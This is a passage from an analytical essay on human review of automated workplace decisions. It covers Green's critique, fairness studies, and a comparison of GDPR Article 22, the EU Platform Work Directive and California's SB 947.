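Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions without human involvement, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

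Green argues that all of these oversight policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack. In experiments, people do not reliably judge how accurate an algorithm is or recognise its mistakes, and explanations do little to help. He concludes that the policies fail to protect people and also do harm. They make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the person checking it, and they leave that person to take the blame for its errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

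The evidence on approval supports much of this argument. An employer that has never tested its reviewers has little basis for claiming that they protect its staff. But people are sometimes better at oversight than the argument suggests. The Allegheny County hotline staff, who had other evidence, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer can be effective if she has enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. Fatigue would undermine her self-control, for example, and a bonus for clearing cases quickly could undermine her intentions. Their account partly answers Green because it attributes people's failures to jobs that organisations could redesign, but it does not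 show that many organisations will redesign them.

Green's alternative also cannot replace the review of individual cases. A public hearing might stop a shop from buying a monitoring system that is often wrong, but it would not reveal that an agent had used one clerk's login on one afternoon. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who make decisions with an algorithm's help, but on appeal, a worker who knows what happened can bring new facts. A reviewer may find it easier to weigh those facts than to judge whether a score is reliable without them. There is much less experimental evidence on whether reviewers use such facts well.

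### What affected people think of review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between processes for reviewing an algorithm's decision. The processes differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. They also considered human review with participation the fairest process.

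Their reasons included dignity and the chance for someone to understand their situation fully. But they also thought the fairest process was the one most likely to give them a favourable outcome. A reviewer who cancelled every warning would probably seem fair by that standard, although many of the cancellations would be mistakes.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines how fair people consider the whole decision process when a person is involved, using the case of a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists about what mattered to them in whoever makes the decision. Then 223 participants read about a city that would use either a fully automated system or a person working with an AI system. The descriptions also varied the type of model and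 whether its data were public.

Participants rated a person working with AI higher on ability and goodwill than the AI alone, and probably higher on integrity. Higher ratings for ability and integrity went with higher ratings for fairness. The type of model and the source of its data had no clear effect of their own on perceived integrity. Two earlier studies cited by Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a system with a human supervisor, so even the effect on perceptions is uncertain.

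Neither study measured whether the decisions were correct. Participants in the second part of the Delft study judged a description and could not know whether the person in it had ten minutes or one second for each case. Fair treatment matters for its own sake, and a worker who feels heard may be more willing to accept a decision against her. But an employer could exploit this by adding a courteous reviewer who never changes a decision. Satisfaction scores would improve while the number of wrong warnings stayed the same. The ticks similarly made readers of an agent's trace more confident in wrong answers, so an employer has to measure accuracy separately.

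### GDPR: when is a decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract. Even then, the company must generally let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR gives the company a month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months in complex cases.

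Because of the word "solely", a company may be able to avoid the article by having someone approve the software's output. Ride-hailing drivers tested this in the Amsterdam District Court, which found in March 2021 that Ola had used a fully automated decision to make deductions from drivers' earnings. But the court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the accounts of drivers deactivated for suspected fraud.

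The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about Uber in April 2023, describing the staff's involvement as little more than "a purely symbolic act". The staff worked in Kraków and had not heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court considered what the reviewers knew and could do as well as whether there were any, which is close to what the experiments suggest a court should ask. Guidelines from European data protection authorities similarly require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

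In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even if a person then makes the final lending decision. An employer that almost always follows a supplier's score might face the same argument.

Enforcement can be severe but slow. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automated deactivations, the second-largest penalty in the GDPR's history. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* (Formosa Deportiva) reports that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for behaviour such as taking detours to inflate fares. The authority also found that software had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this last finding,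 says it will appeal, and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's statement that it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations over ratings in 2022. The fine therefore came at least four years after the practices ended, and it does not itself compensate the drivers. Because it concerns missing human involvement, it is little evidence of how many decisions a competent reviewer would have changed.

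### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more specific about the reviewer. It covers people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on automated decisions protect the self-employed as well as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss or punish these staff for overriding a decision.

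Under Article 11, the worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. For a suspension, the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate the worker if it can't.

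The Directive avoids the dispute over "solely" by also covering decisions that software merely supported. It also gives overseers more real authority than the GDPR does, because they have less reason to fear losing their jobs for disagreeing. It is weaker on evidence. The worker can tell the contact person about a closed road or a wrong photo, but nothing in the two articles obliges the reviewer to look beyond the platform's own data, or requires the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision. The two-week limit protects workers who need a quick answer, but an understaffed platform could meet it by spending less time on each case.

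Most workers cannot yet use these rights. Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and until they do, a courier generally cannot rely on it against a private platform. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for the Directive, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready in late November, while eight states had not published a draft. The day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026) put the number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists Lithuania as the fourth, and 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive.

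The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules.

### California's SB 947

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The prohibition takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

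That last rule gives the reviewer considerable power, because her finding binds the employer. But the evidence she has to use may not be independent. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), she can corroborate the decision either with the data "collected or used to produce the ADS output" (an ADS is an automated decision system) or with other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The shop could therefore comply by checking the clerk's score only against the ledger entries that produced it, all of which carry the clerk's name.

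The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the bill went further in June 2026, when it required an "independent investigation", covered independent contractors, and applied to deactivation. It would also have let workers obtain a copy of the data the system had used, along with any corroborating evidence. Under the final law, an employee can get only a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) confirms that the protections for gig workers were among the parts removed. Most of California's app-based drivers count as independent contractors, so the law leaves out many of the workers most familiar with automated dismissal.

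The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. This notice comes with the decision, so she may have had no chance to give her side during the review. The law gives her no right to an appeal and sets no minimum time for the review or deadline for answering her questions.

It is also somewhat unclear when the duty to corroborate applies. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer might avoid both the corroboration and the notice by claiming that a manager weighed the score along with other things. This is harder because the employer bears the burden of proof once someone has shown that it used an automated system. However, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to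 Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) states that the law gives workers no right of their own to sue. They depend mainly on the state's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

### The three laws compared

The experiments suggest asking whether a law gives the reviewer independent evidence, enough time, and the power to reverse the decision.

| | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
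|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision | People who work through platforms | Employees in California facing discipline or dismissal |
| Independent evidence | The worker can give her view, but the company need not seek other evidence | The worker can discuss the facts, but the company need not seek other evidence | Optional, because the original data may be enough |
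| Time | A response within one to three months, with no minimum time for each case | A reply within two weeks, and enough staff for oversight | No deadline and no minimum time |
| Power to reverse | Required by the guidelines and considered by the courts | Required, with protection for overseers who use it | The employer cannot use an output that the reviewer rejects |

The Directive gives the reviewer the most support, but none of these laws guarantees both independent evidence and enough time to consider it. The Directive would not cover the refund clerk, because she works for an ordinary shop. In Europe she would have to show that her warning was solely automated and serious enough to count under the GDPR. In California she would get a notice and the name of someone to contact, but no second hearing.

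The Directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect workers. A platform could use this evaluation to test its reviewers on past cases where the right answer is known, including both wrong and justified deactivations, and record how often they judge each kind correctly. None of the three laws requires such a test.
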